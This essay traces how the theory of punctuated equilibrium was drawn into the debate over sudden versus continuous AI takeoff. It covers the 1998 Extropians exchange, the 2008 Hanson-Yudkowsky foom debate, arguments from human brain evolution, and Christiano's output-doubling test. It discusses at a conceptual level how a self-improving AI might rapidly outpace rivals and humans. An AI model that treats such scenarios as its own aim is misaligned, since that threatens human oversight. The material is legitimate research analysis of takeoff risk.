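# Punctuated equilibrium and the debate over sudden or continuous AI takeoff

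## Punctuated equilibrium and its first use in the AI debate, 1998

Punctuated equilibrium is a theory about the pace at which species change, proposed in 1972 by the American palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould. They held that most species change little for most of their existence, and that most change comes in geologically short bursts when new species form. Some writers on artificial intelligence have cited the theory, or the rapid rise of human beings, in an argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They reason that if life changed little for long periods and then changed suddenly, AI may do the same. Others have replied that the fossils show no such sudden change, or that whatever they show does not apply to AI. The argument goes back at least to a mailing list in September 1998.

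### The theory of 1972

Eldredge and Gould (1972), in *Punctuated Equilibria*, argued against what they called phyletic gradualism, the view that a whole population turns slowly and evenly into a new species across all or most of its range. On that view, the fossil record should contain long series of intermediate forms, but such series are scarce. Darwin blamed the imperfection of the record, and palaeontologists did the same for a century. Eldredge and Gould proposed that many of the breaks between forms are real. They drew on the study of living animals, where most biologists had come to accept that a new species starts as a small population isolated at the edge of its parent species' range.

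Such a population can change fast. Few migrants reach it, so interbreeding with the main population does not keep diluting new traits, and, as a commentary in *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* explains, changes spread easily when numbers are small. Conditions at the edge of the species' range may also differ from those at the centre, which alters the selection pressure, meaning how strongly differences in a trait affect survival and reproduction. Eldredge and Gould expected most of the divergence to come early, while the population was still small and adjusting to local conditions. Once the new species had established itself, they expected stasis, a long period in which a lineage's average traits fluctuate but show little net change.

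"Fast" here means fast on a geological timescale. Suppose a species takes 40,000 years to form and lasts four million. For an animal that breeds once a year, 40,000 years is 40,000 generations, ample time for ordinary natural selection, but it is only 1% of the species' span. Rock layers rarely preserve a detailed record of so short a period. In the simulated deposits of *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, the time between one sampled layer and the next ranged from under a thousand years to over half a million. Where the gap is 100,000 years, the whole transformation can fall between two samples. The transformation also probably happened somewhere else, so a collector at a single cliff finds only the fully formed species that migrated there.

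Eldredge's work on the trilobite *Phacops rana* is an example of the evidence for punctuated equilibrium. The species lived in the seas of Devonian North America, and its eye lenses were arranged in vertical rows. The oldest populations had 18 rows. At the north-eastern edge of the range, one sample includes both animals with 18 rows and animals whose first row is reduced or missing, and all later populations there had 17. The 18-row form stayed unchanged in the inland seas until it died out and the 17-row form moved in. A similar reduction, to 15 rows, followed later, and the spread of that form inland was "instantaneous in terms of our biostratigraphic resolution". This account rests on two variable samples, and Eldredge and Gould admitted that there was then little hard evidence for either picture of evolution in general.

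Punctuated equilibrium does not require large mutations. The idea that a single mutation can produce a new species belongs to the older school of Hugo de Vries, which Eldredge and Gould regarded as long dead. The two are still easy to confuse. In *Taking the temperature of punctuated equilibrium on its semicentennial*, Yacobucci, Schopf and Goldsmith (2025) asked 122 respondents, mostly palaeontologists and biologists, whether they agreed with true and false statements about the theory. About 48% wrongly agreed that, in the theory, form changes within a few generations, and 26% that new species arise from one or a few mutations. The sample was small and self-selected, but the mistake matters for the AI debate because a change within a few generations would be a much better precedent for a sudden leap in AI than one spread over tens of thousands of years.

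### What the fossil sequences show

For decades palaeontologists argued over individual cases, and reviewers who read much the same literature came to opposite conclusions. Gene Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, used statistics instead. He took measurements of a trait through successive layers and tested which of three models fitted them best. In stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. In a random walk, each step is as likely to go up as down, so the trait can wander a long way without any trend. In directional change, the steps go one way on average. *Through Time and Across Traits* points out that these steps can be small, because a trend depends on consistent bias rather than step size.

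Hunt had 251 series from 53 lineages, with between 6 and 114 samples in each. In his slides for a Paleontological Society short course, he reported that 5% were directional, 49% were random walks and 46% showed stasis. In 2015, Hunt and two colleagues fitted models to 709 series and found uniform stasis in 38% and a directional trend in 9%. In 2016, Voje found 34% and 12% in 450 series, some of which were also in the 2015 study. So the steady trends of phyletic gradualism are rare, as Eldredge and Gould predicted, while stasis is common but not the rule. Stasis also becomes less likely as a series gets longer, as would be expected if species eventually move away from their original form.

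These percentages are less certain than they look. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) found that with realistic measurement errors, Hunt's method estimates very poorly how much the steps vary, so it can overestimate or underestimate directional change. In *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, Lieberman and Strotz (2025) consider the theory highly supported and attribute most of the recent challenges to shifting definitions of its terms.

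Besides stasis, the theory claims that change comes in bursts when lineages split. This claim is harder to test because researchers have rarely found a split recorded in fossils, so they have to infer the bursts from family trees. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, built a model that estimates gradual and abrupt change separately on every branch. They found bursts at branching points in a family of enzymes, in the Indo-European languages and in the bodies of cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives). In cephalopods, they estimated that 99% of the change in form coincided with the origin of species.

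That striking number comes from one group of animals and depends on the model. When Hunt tried a comparable method on a genus of deep-sea crustaceans with good fossil coverage, the share of change due to bursts could have been almost anything from zero to 100% for most of the traits he measured. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* reports that episodes of directional change among mammals accumulated at a constant rate per lineage. Bursts at branching do seem to happen, but nobody can yet say how much of evolution they account for.

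### Jumps, growth rates and thresholds

The phrase has spread beyond palaeontology. *Approaches to Macroevolution* criticises how it has become "a blanket term for any pattern of sudden change", in fields as different as linguistics and education policy. *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (2024) proposes "punctuated evolution" for step-like patterns outside the fossil record, partly to stop people arguing from a metaphor. In the AI debate, "sudden" has at least three meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

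A jump in level occurs when a quantity moves abruptly to a value far above its earlier trend. Suppose a measure starts at 100 in year 0 and grows by 10% a year, reaching 110 in year 1 and 121 in year 2. On that trend it would reach 133 in year 3. If it reaches 1,000 instead, it is at a level it would otherwise have reached in year 24. Growth may then continue at 10% a year.

A change in growth rate differs in that the quantity starts to grow faster without jumping to a new value. If the same measure's growth rises from 10% to 30% a year, it goes from 121 to 157, 204 and 266 over the next three years. No single figure is startling, but ten years after the change the measure is about 1,670, compared with 314 at the old rate.

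A threshold effect occurs when a small, smooth change in a cause produces a large change in its consequences. For example, if an outbreak starts with 100 cases and each case infects 0.9 others on average, it dies out after about 1,000 cases in all. If each case infects 1.1 others, the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. This difference of 0.2 can arise without any sudden change in the virus.

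A continuous takeoff has no large jump in level, but it can still be very fast. A measure of ability that doubled every week would pass through every intermediate value and end the year more than four quadrillion times higher. Biologists have had to make the same distinction between continuity and speed. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* quotes Mayr on the "independence of gradualness and evolutionary rate", meaning that a population can change quickly by small steps. Eldredge and Gould proposed that isolated populations changed in this way.

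### The exchange of September 1998

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught young programmer, was circulating a plan for what he called a seed AI, a program that would make itself more intelligent by rewriting its own code. Robin Hanson was an economist, then at Berkeley. Their debate began with a sceptical remark by a third member, Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastic superintelligence would follow at once.

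Yudkowsky (1998), in a message of 8 September, predicted that a seed AI would advance in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Either each gain in intelligence makes the program efficient enough to sustain further gains, or the process stalls. Hanson had asked what this prediction rested on, if not on analogy with other cases in which intelligence has grown. He had argued from human history that people take the easy improvements first, whole economies improve together, and most growth is the sum of many small steps. Yudkowsky replied that it was no time for reasoning by analogy, but went on to use an analogy himself. He conceded that Hanson's lessons held for the last 50,000 years, but said that on any larger scale punctuated equilibrium seemed to be the rule, "slow stability for eons, then a sudden leap". He called the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, "a very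 sharp event".

Two days later, Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that a "short" time in this context was short only compared with a million years. He argued that any breakthroughs had been "breakthroughs in the growth rates feasible, not in the absolute level". The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. History might well be a reason to expect faster growth in future, but that was very different from expecting "AI gods in a few weeks".

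Yudkowsky made a fair objection to the example in his reply of 10 September. He argued that evolution had raised human smartness, which had then sped up the growth of culture and population. A headcount measures population growth, so it cannot show whether smartness itself jumped. But he offered no measurement of smartness either, and nobody in the discussion raised the fossil evidence on brain size. The two men were also forecasting different quantities. Hanson used "explosive growth" to mean a sudden and very rapid expansion of the world economy, while Yudkowsky was thinking of the abilities of one program.

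In the same message, Yudkowsky cited a press release about recent work by the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr, who had modelled the sizes of the mutations by which a population adapts. In Orr's model, the sizes followed an exponential curve, with a few large mutations and many more small ones. Yudkowsky thought this resembled his breakthroughs and bottlenecks.

Hanson then read the paper. On 23 September, Hanson (1998) explained in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* that Orr's model has a population climbing a hill towards the best available form. Large steps help while the population is far from the top, but only small ones help near it, so the genes that become fixed along the way include both large and small changes. However, the model assumes that the best form shifts suddenly and then stays put. If it instead drifts at about the pace the population can follow, the effect disappears.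 Orr's paper could not be evidence for punctuation because it had assumed it.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this the same day. He wrote that punctuated equilibrium was a pattern in the fossil record that needed explaining, and that it neither required nor ruled out single mutations with large benefits. It was "not even necessarily relevant" to the course of a seed AI. Most explanations of the pattern either have nothing to do with the shape of the hill or depend on barriers to change that would not hinder an intelligent designer. Orr's version had attracted him because it seemed to carry over well to AI.

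Hanson also applied punctuated equilibrium to AI but reached a different conclusion. He replied that, on his reading of the field, researchers had found the big ideas early and fewer of them over time, and that none of the ideas they were still finding was large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky accepted this account of the past but not the implication that the big ideas needed for human-level AI had already been found.

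Another member, Curt Adams, defended Orr, arguing that the evidence lay in earlier genetic work that had found the same exponential pattern in the genes that separate species. Hanson asked over how many orders of magnitude anyone had observed it. In a passage that Adams quoted back to him, Hanson wrote that if the pace of environmental change varies only tenfold, punctuated equilibrium is right in a sense, but small changes still dominate, "sometimes tiny and sometimes very tiny". The AI question depended on how concentrated in time biological innovation had been, which a burst of new species does not settle. Hanson later suggested that a large species might accumulate useful variants during periods of little change, which small offshoots would then try in combination.

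Although Adams defended Orr, he thought punctuated equilibrium "a poor model" for leaps in intelligence. He observed that African lakes have produced a great many new fish species, which are all still just fish. His point holds whatever the rates of evolution were, because Eldredge and Gould counted rows of lenses and compared the shapes of shells, and a lineage can change its form abruptly without becoming more capable.

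Yudkowsky's remaining argument was feedback. He had used it from the start, and on 10 September, thirteen days before his concession, he had expressed it as the equation y' = P(y), where y is the AI's ability and y' is the rate at which it improves. A seed AI's rate of improvement depends on the ability it has already reached, whereas in human evolution an outside process sets the rate. Yudkowsky did not treat the equation as a forecast, and offered to bet all his worldly possessions that no AI would follow it. After the concession, his case depended more on the feedback argument. He wrote on 23 September that even if there were no big ideas left to find, positive feedback "generally turns even a smooth curve steep/flat".

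Whether it does depends on P. Let y start at 1 and measure time in years. If P(y) = 0.1y, ability grows by a constant percentage and reaches about 2.5 after nine years. If P(y) = 0.1y², it reaches 10 after nine years and goes to infinity at year ten. If P(y) = 0.1√y, it reaches only 2.1 after nine years, and its percentage growth keeps slowing. All three cases involve feedback, and none contains a jump in level, although the squared version would appear to jump if ability were measured only once a decade.

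Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, argued that positive feedback in the usual sense was old, and so was the ability to redesign AI programs. He wrote, "Neither of these considerations obviously suggests a break with history." He had already argued that cultures are as self-enhancing as one likes, because they change what they teach their young. Yudkowsky answered that in the human case one thing improves another, whereas a seed AI improves the thing that does the improving. That is a real difference in structure, but it does not by itself show how fast the AI would improve.

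On 24 September, Yudkowsky came closest to explaining what would make AI progress sudden. He described an AI that optimises its own code while its computing power stays constant, with each gain in intelligence allowing a further optimisation. He presumed that the gains add up to a finite total, which would mean a bottleneck if it is small and a breakthrough if it is large. In the simplest case, each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, so a first gain of 1 leads to a total of 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. This is a threshold effect, with the same arithmetic as the infection. Yudkowsky later wrote about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. In 1998 neither he nor Hanson had an estimate of these returns.

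## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate of 2008 and the human fossil record

In November and December 2008, ten years after their mailing-list exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their disagreement on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed. They argued about foom, a very fast takeoff driven by an AI that improves itself, usually within one project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Early in the debate, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

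Yudkowsky conceded in 1998 that punctuated equilibrium might have no bearing on AI. In the 2008 debate, he listed things that could cause a sudden change, with examples from human ancestry and nuclear physics.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky used "cascade" for a series of changes, each making the next more likely. He guessed that as human ancestors got better at modelling one another, they also got better at modelling themselves, that this made language possible, and that language brought politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit a rival. The series never started in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky wrote that "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs", meaning that natural selection did not have to speed up at any point, because each improvement brought others within reach.

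Suppose selection needs 10,000 generations on average to find any one improvement within reach. If each discovery brings one new improvement within reach, ten discoveries take 100,000 generations. If each brings two, the number within reach grows by one with every discovery, so the waits shrink from 10,000 generations to 5,000, then 3,333, then 2,500, and ten discoveries take about 29,000. A collector with one skull from every 50,000 generations would see a jump, even though selection had worked at the same pace throughout. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a guess from a single case, and that we cannot tell from fossils which change came first.

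A cycle repeats the same step, feeding its output back in as input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At a k of 0.9994, one stray neutron starts a chain that averages about 1,700 neutrons and then dies out, so the instrument reading rises and levels off. At 1.0006, the reading keeps rising. Fermi's reactor reached that value on 2 December, and its output doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before he shut it down after 28 minutes.

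The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor shows a threshold effect. The neutron count rose without a jump, and slowly enough for Fermi to control. Yudkowsky added in 2013 that the growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission decay. Without these neutrons, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction's ability to sustain itself therefore depends on k, but how fast it grows depends on the length of each cycle.

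One reader of the original post objected that Fermi had used a theory to predict that the reactor would go critical between layers 56 and 57, whereas Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI. The objection seems right. Yudkowsky himself noted that a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so there is no obvious unit for measuring its k.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean abstract knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He used "recursion" to mean an AI redesigning the part of itself that does the designing. Recursion does not guarantee a takeoff. Yudkowsky imagined a program that speeds up other programs by 20% and runs on its own code. The faster version can find a few more speedups, but the total gain levels off at 25%, the same kind of finite sum that he had described in 1998. Eurisko, a program of the 1980s, could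 rewrite its rules for inventing rules, but its progress also stalled.

### Hanson's history of growth

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson also described the past as steady growth "punctuated by rare transitions", but each transition changed the growth rate. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his IEEE Spectrum article from the same year, gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foraging populations, 900 years for farming populations and about 15 years for the industrial economy. Each new mode of growth was 60 to 250 times as fast as the last, and each took over in less time than the old one needed to double.

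If this happened again, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own ratios give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). The week-to-month range resembles the results in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version has three modes and puts the next doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Another version fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and allows anything from 18 days to four years. He had two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thinks long-run data of this kind are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal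 argument.

Hanson's forecast was therefore hardly conservative. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would grow. He expected the whole economy to speed up because he thought innovation was rarely "lumpy", meaning concentrated in a few large gains, and consisted mostly of small improvements by the people who build and use things. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. Citations are a rough measure because they count how often researchers refer to a result, not how much it lets anyone do.

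Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and hypertext as tools for building better tools. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few key ideas. Yudkowsky thought the comparison absurd, since a mouse barely improves its user's ability to invent the next one. The case is decent evidence about a clever team with a head start, though it supports few conclusions about a machine that can change how it thinks.

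In a more recent recap, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected the transition "sometime in the next few centuries". It would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. This transition is later and milder than in the 2008 forecast, but it is still a change in growth rate across the whole economy.

### Why human advantages did not spread to chimpanzees

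If a leader's gains spread to its rivals, nobody gets far ahead. Human ancestors did get far ahead of chimpanzees, which Hanson and Yudkowsky both attributed to the way genes spread. Genes pass from parents to offspring, so once the two lineages had stopped interbreeding, a mutation that improved human brains could not spread to chimpanzees. Viruses occasionally carry genes between species, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, almost none crossed between these two lineages.

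*Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a sceptic asks why chimpanzees, with 95% of the same genes as humans, should not do 95% as well. In a comment on it, Hanson observed that human innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how much the first people to have them can gain. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements with each other, no human could install a better algorithm in a human brain.

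That answer explains how people might fall behind AIs in general, but not how one AI would leave the rest behind. AI companies can hire each other's engineers, read each other's papers and study each other's products, so they are much less like separate species than AIs and humans are. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the conditions under which they would closely resemble species: only a few leading projects, which keep most of their research secret, and code so idiosyncratic that rivals could not use it even if they obtained it.

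The size of the leader's advantage also depends on how fast its ability grows. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does after seven days. If the leader's ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable as the rival. Leaks that keep rivals nearly level when growth is slow can therefore be useless to them when growth is fast. This supports Yudkowsky only if growth is already fast, which was the point in dispute.

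### The evolutionary argument of 2013

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is Yudkowsky's attempt to identify what evidence could settle that point. The central unknown is the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky argues from evolution that natural selection kept improving the brains of human ancestors, with no sign that each gain was much harder to achieve than the last. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. This argument does not depend on either stasis or a burst of change.

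Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve, replacing evolution's outside pressure with the feedback he had described in 1998. Let E be the total effort spent so far. If ability is cE, where c is a constant, and the AI spends effort in proportion to its ability, then E grows exponentially. If ability grows only as the logarithm of E, so that each equal gain takes ten times the effort of the one before, the feedback adds very little. This is why he looked for signs of diminishing returns. But c for a machine cannot be estimated from the human record, so even if ability grows linearly with E, the doubling time could be a century, which would not be a foom, or an hour, which would.

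Yudkowsky's argument from brain size uses the Jevons paradox from economics, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. If lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on it in total. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he inferred that better "algorithms", the brain's ways of processing information, had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

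The inference is reasonable but not secure. Brains can also grow because food becomes easier to get, which makes a larger brain easier to sustain even if it works the same way. Yudkowsky himself said that the growth gives only a qualitative result. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and concluded that recent selection for size has not been strong. He allowed that returns on brain size, or on thinking itself, may have levelled off.

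A harder objection is that some gains can happen only once. People reached the Moon because many of them could pool their knowledge through speech and writing over centuries. Hanson (2011) argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that culture gives only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, after which knowledge accumulates. If so, most of the human advantage came from crossing one threshold, and an AI built by people who had already crossed it would not get the same gain.

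Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist but doubted that a species as young as ours was already 99% of the way past them. He suggested that humans, who have to compress their thoughts into words, are perhaps only 1% of the way to what communication can do, while AIs could copy skills directly. He also acknowledged the counterargument that going from no sharing to 1% might be worth far more than going from 1% to 99%. As he said, we can't tell from growth records which possibility is right. But the more of human success we attribute to language, the less evidence we have that better brains bring steady returns.

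Yudkowsky had another argument against diminishing returns. If each step had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over. Hanson's threshold also explains why no species came close, since one with slightly too little culture to cross it would be left far behind.

### Rising selection pressure and hard steps

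In 2008 Yudkowsky said that natural selection did not speed up in human ancestors. By 2013 he thought it had almost certainly shifted towards the brain, because a better brain became more valuable as these ancestors competed more by thinking. This weakens any argument based on dates, because if selection on brains was ten times as strong in the last million years as before, steady growth over time may be consistent with falling returns on selection.

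He argued that returns cannot have fallen too far, or the mutations would not have spread at all. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s gives its bearer 1 + s times the average number of offspring. It has a probability of about 2s of taking over the population and, if it does, needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the probability is about 6%, so chance eliminates about 94 of every 100 such mutations. The ones that take over need about 875 generations (2 × 13.12 / 0.03). With an advantage of 0.3%, the probability falls to about 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations.

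The formula rules out a long series of improvements that barely helped anyone to reproduce. But s measures reproductive success, not intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny difference in cleverness can lead to a large difference in offspring. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and said that, to the extent it happened, the human record overstates what a machine would gain. Christiano later objected more broadly that evolution had not been selecting for intelligence.

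Human intelligence might also have been a matter of luck, requiring an event so improbable that it happens on almost no planet. Only the planets where it happened would have anyone to notice. Yudkowsky applied a result of Hanson's about such "hard steps". If many burglars each have five locks to pick in five hours, and every lock takes far longer than that on average, the few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however different the locks were, because only those who pick every lock quickly finish at all. The hard steps on Earth should likewise lie far apart. With five of them in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took five million years or less is about 0.6%. The chance rises to about 6% for 50 million years, roughly the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans.

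So human intelligence probably evolved from chimpanzee-level intelligence too quickly to have required a hard step. This holds only if the step could not have begun before that level existed. A wait that began with the first mammals would have been much longer, and Yudkowsky allowed for a hard step before *Australopithecus*.

To apply the argument to AI, he had to relate what is hard for evolution to what is hard for engineers. He proposed that engineering should generally be easier because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless. He would therefore be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, when evolution had covered most of the distance before *Homo erectus*. But he recognised that an upper limit on how hard each stage is does not determine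 how hard the stages are relative to each other. He also saw that an AI might match *Homo erectus* on many tasks while working differently inside, as chess programs beat people by different methods, and in that case we would learn little from comparing the stages.

### Gene spread and the fossil record of brain size

At 25 years per generation, the 875 generations in Yudkowsky's example come to about 22,000 years. The visible change takes less time, because the gene is either very rare or nearly universal for most of that period. By the same formula, it goes from 10% of the population to 90% in about 146 generations, or under 4,000 years. A gap between fossil samples can easily be longer than that, so one such gene could transform a population between one sample and the next, and a series of them could look like smooth change. The 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* have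 room for about 80 such spreads one after another, and for many more if the genes do not depend on one another.

Yudkowsky claimed, from his own reading of a published chart, that brain size had risen in a straight line or somewhat faster. Later work has mostly supported him. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du and colleagues (2018) studied the volume of fossil braincases and found that a gradual increase best described brain size across the human family as a whole. Growth within lineages accounted for 64% of the increase if they split the fossils into many species, and 88% if they recognised fewer. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the loss of smaller-brained relatives.

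Püschel and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, covered about seven million years and accounted for differences in body size. They too traced the increase to growth within species, and found that this growth was faster in more recent species. Neither result looks like punctuated equilibrium, and both fit the 2013 argument much better than they fit the "very sharp event" of 1998.

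The gradual trend may be uneven over shorter periods. Du and colleagues compared it with a model of change from one generation to the next and concluded that episodes of directional selection, too short for the known fossils to resolve, had probably alternated with stasis or random drift. That is consistent with the 22,000-year calculation, but such bursts would be small changes within a species, and together they would still add up to a gradual trend.

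Brain size is also a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky put its correlation with IQ among living people at around 0.3, so size accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores, and some of that may reflect childhood nutrition or disease. He thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in how their brains work, which skull volume does not measure. The same smooth curve would result whether thinking improved a little in every generation or changed abruptly once people could talk.

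## Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and the comparison of chimpanzees with humans

Much of the later argument compares living chimpanzees with living humans instead of relying on fossils. As a case for a sudden takeoff, the comparison has five steps:

1. Chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts. The most obvious difference is that ours are three or four times larger.
2. The two lineages split only a few million years ago, which left natural selection little time to redesign anything.
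3. Humans are nevertheless vastly more powerful. They have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way.
4. A small change to a mind can therefore make an enormous difference to what it can do.
5. AI developers may make a change of this kind, and their AI would then pull ahead as abruptly as humans did.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* presents a version of the comparison between chimpanzees and humans as the usual evidence that AI progress will be discontinuous. People disagree about what the comparison implies for a technology that is built on purpose, but hardly anyone disputes the facts about brains and dates.

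### Fitness and usefulness

Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on making AI do what its designers intend, wrote an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He expected AI to accelerate continuously across the economy or within a large firm, and thought a breakthrough by a small group less likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world.

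Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they are roughly a slightly worse version of us and have transformed nothing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes Christiano's explanation at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano starts by arguing that a chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building on what earlier generations learned. Simple changes could well have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but natural selection did little to favour those changes.

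Selection pressure can also shift quickly as an animal and its surroundings change, so a skill that hardly mattered can start to matter a great deal and may then improve fast. Selection cannot favour a skill for its future use to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and people who pass on what they know barely benefit from doing so, though their group gains enormously.

Christiano concluded that a trait under selection changes gradually, while everything else about the animal can change abruptly. He saw the same pattern in technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. AI developers, however, are trying to make AI useful from the start, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. If general intelligence helps a lot, they will accept slow and expensive systems to get some of it early. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would then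 be useful enough to sell, even though it would work poorly.

He also argued that we can learn only a limited amount from the human example. Suppose that, before considering chimpanzees, someone gives a 20% chance that intelligence has a built-in threshold, a 50% chance that it has none but selection pressure shifted as Christiano describes, and a 30% chance of neither. Suppose too that a threshold or a shift would certainly produce a human leap, and that there would be no leap without one of them. Since the leap happened, "neither" is ruled out, and the probability of a threshold rises to only 29% (20 out of 70). If the shift had started at 5%, with the threshold still at 20%, the threshold would have risen to 80% (20 out of 25). How strongly the human example supports a threshold therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's explanation was beforehand.

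AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes much the same reply and also questions whether there was a leap at all. Natural selection favoured the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. By that standard, it is unclear that humans outdid earlier hominids by more than those hominids had outdone other animals. Humans may also owe their success more to what groups can do with language than to individual intelligence. As for brain size, if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should be using a great deal of it long before AI reaches human level. AI Impacts considers the argument for a discontinuity weak but says further research could make it compelling, for instance by showing that individual humans are radically better than apes at something natural selection had plausibly been favouring.

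### A test by world output

Christiano proposed a test for what he called a slow takeoff, which is a kind of continuous takeoff. World output must double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts took this to mean that the four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Here are two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100:

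| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 15% | 127 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 22% | 154 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 35% | 208 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 60% | 333 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 110% | 700 | 3,000% | 3,594 |

Path A passes because output doubles over the first four years, before the first one-year doubling starts late in year 5. Path B fails because output grows by less than 13% in the four years before explosive growth begins. Christiano himself describes a fast takeoff as a leap from 3% growth to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

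Path A is "slow" only by comparison. Christiano put recent world growth at 3% to 4% a year, which doubles output in roughly 18 to 23 years. He expected AI to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year some years before it reached 100%. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Ngo suggested classing both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views as fast takeoff and comparing them with Hanson's, in which AI moves the economy onto a steeper exponential curve.

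### Ngo's two questions

Ngo thought Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument depended on whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Christiano seems to need both to be true. Ngo gave the first a 50% probability and the second 30%, though he found it very hard to make either question precise. By "simple" he meant something that moderate selection for culture could bring about in, say, 100,000 years.

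He considered three reasons why chimpanzees never developed a culture like ours. He thought Christiano's explanation was the most likely, at 45%. On this view, culture would have been useful, but selection did not favour it directly. Language requires a speaker and a listener who trusts what the speaker says. Yet other cooperative behaviour has evolved despite this obstacle, perhaps by starting among relatives, so it is odd that culture did not.

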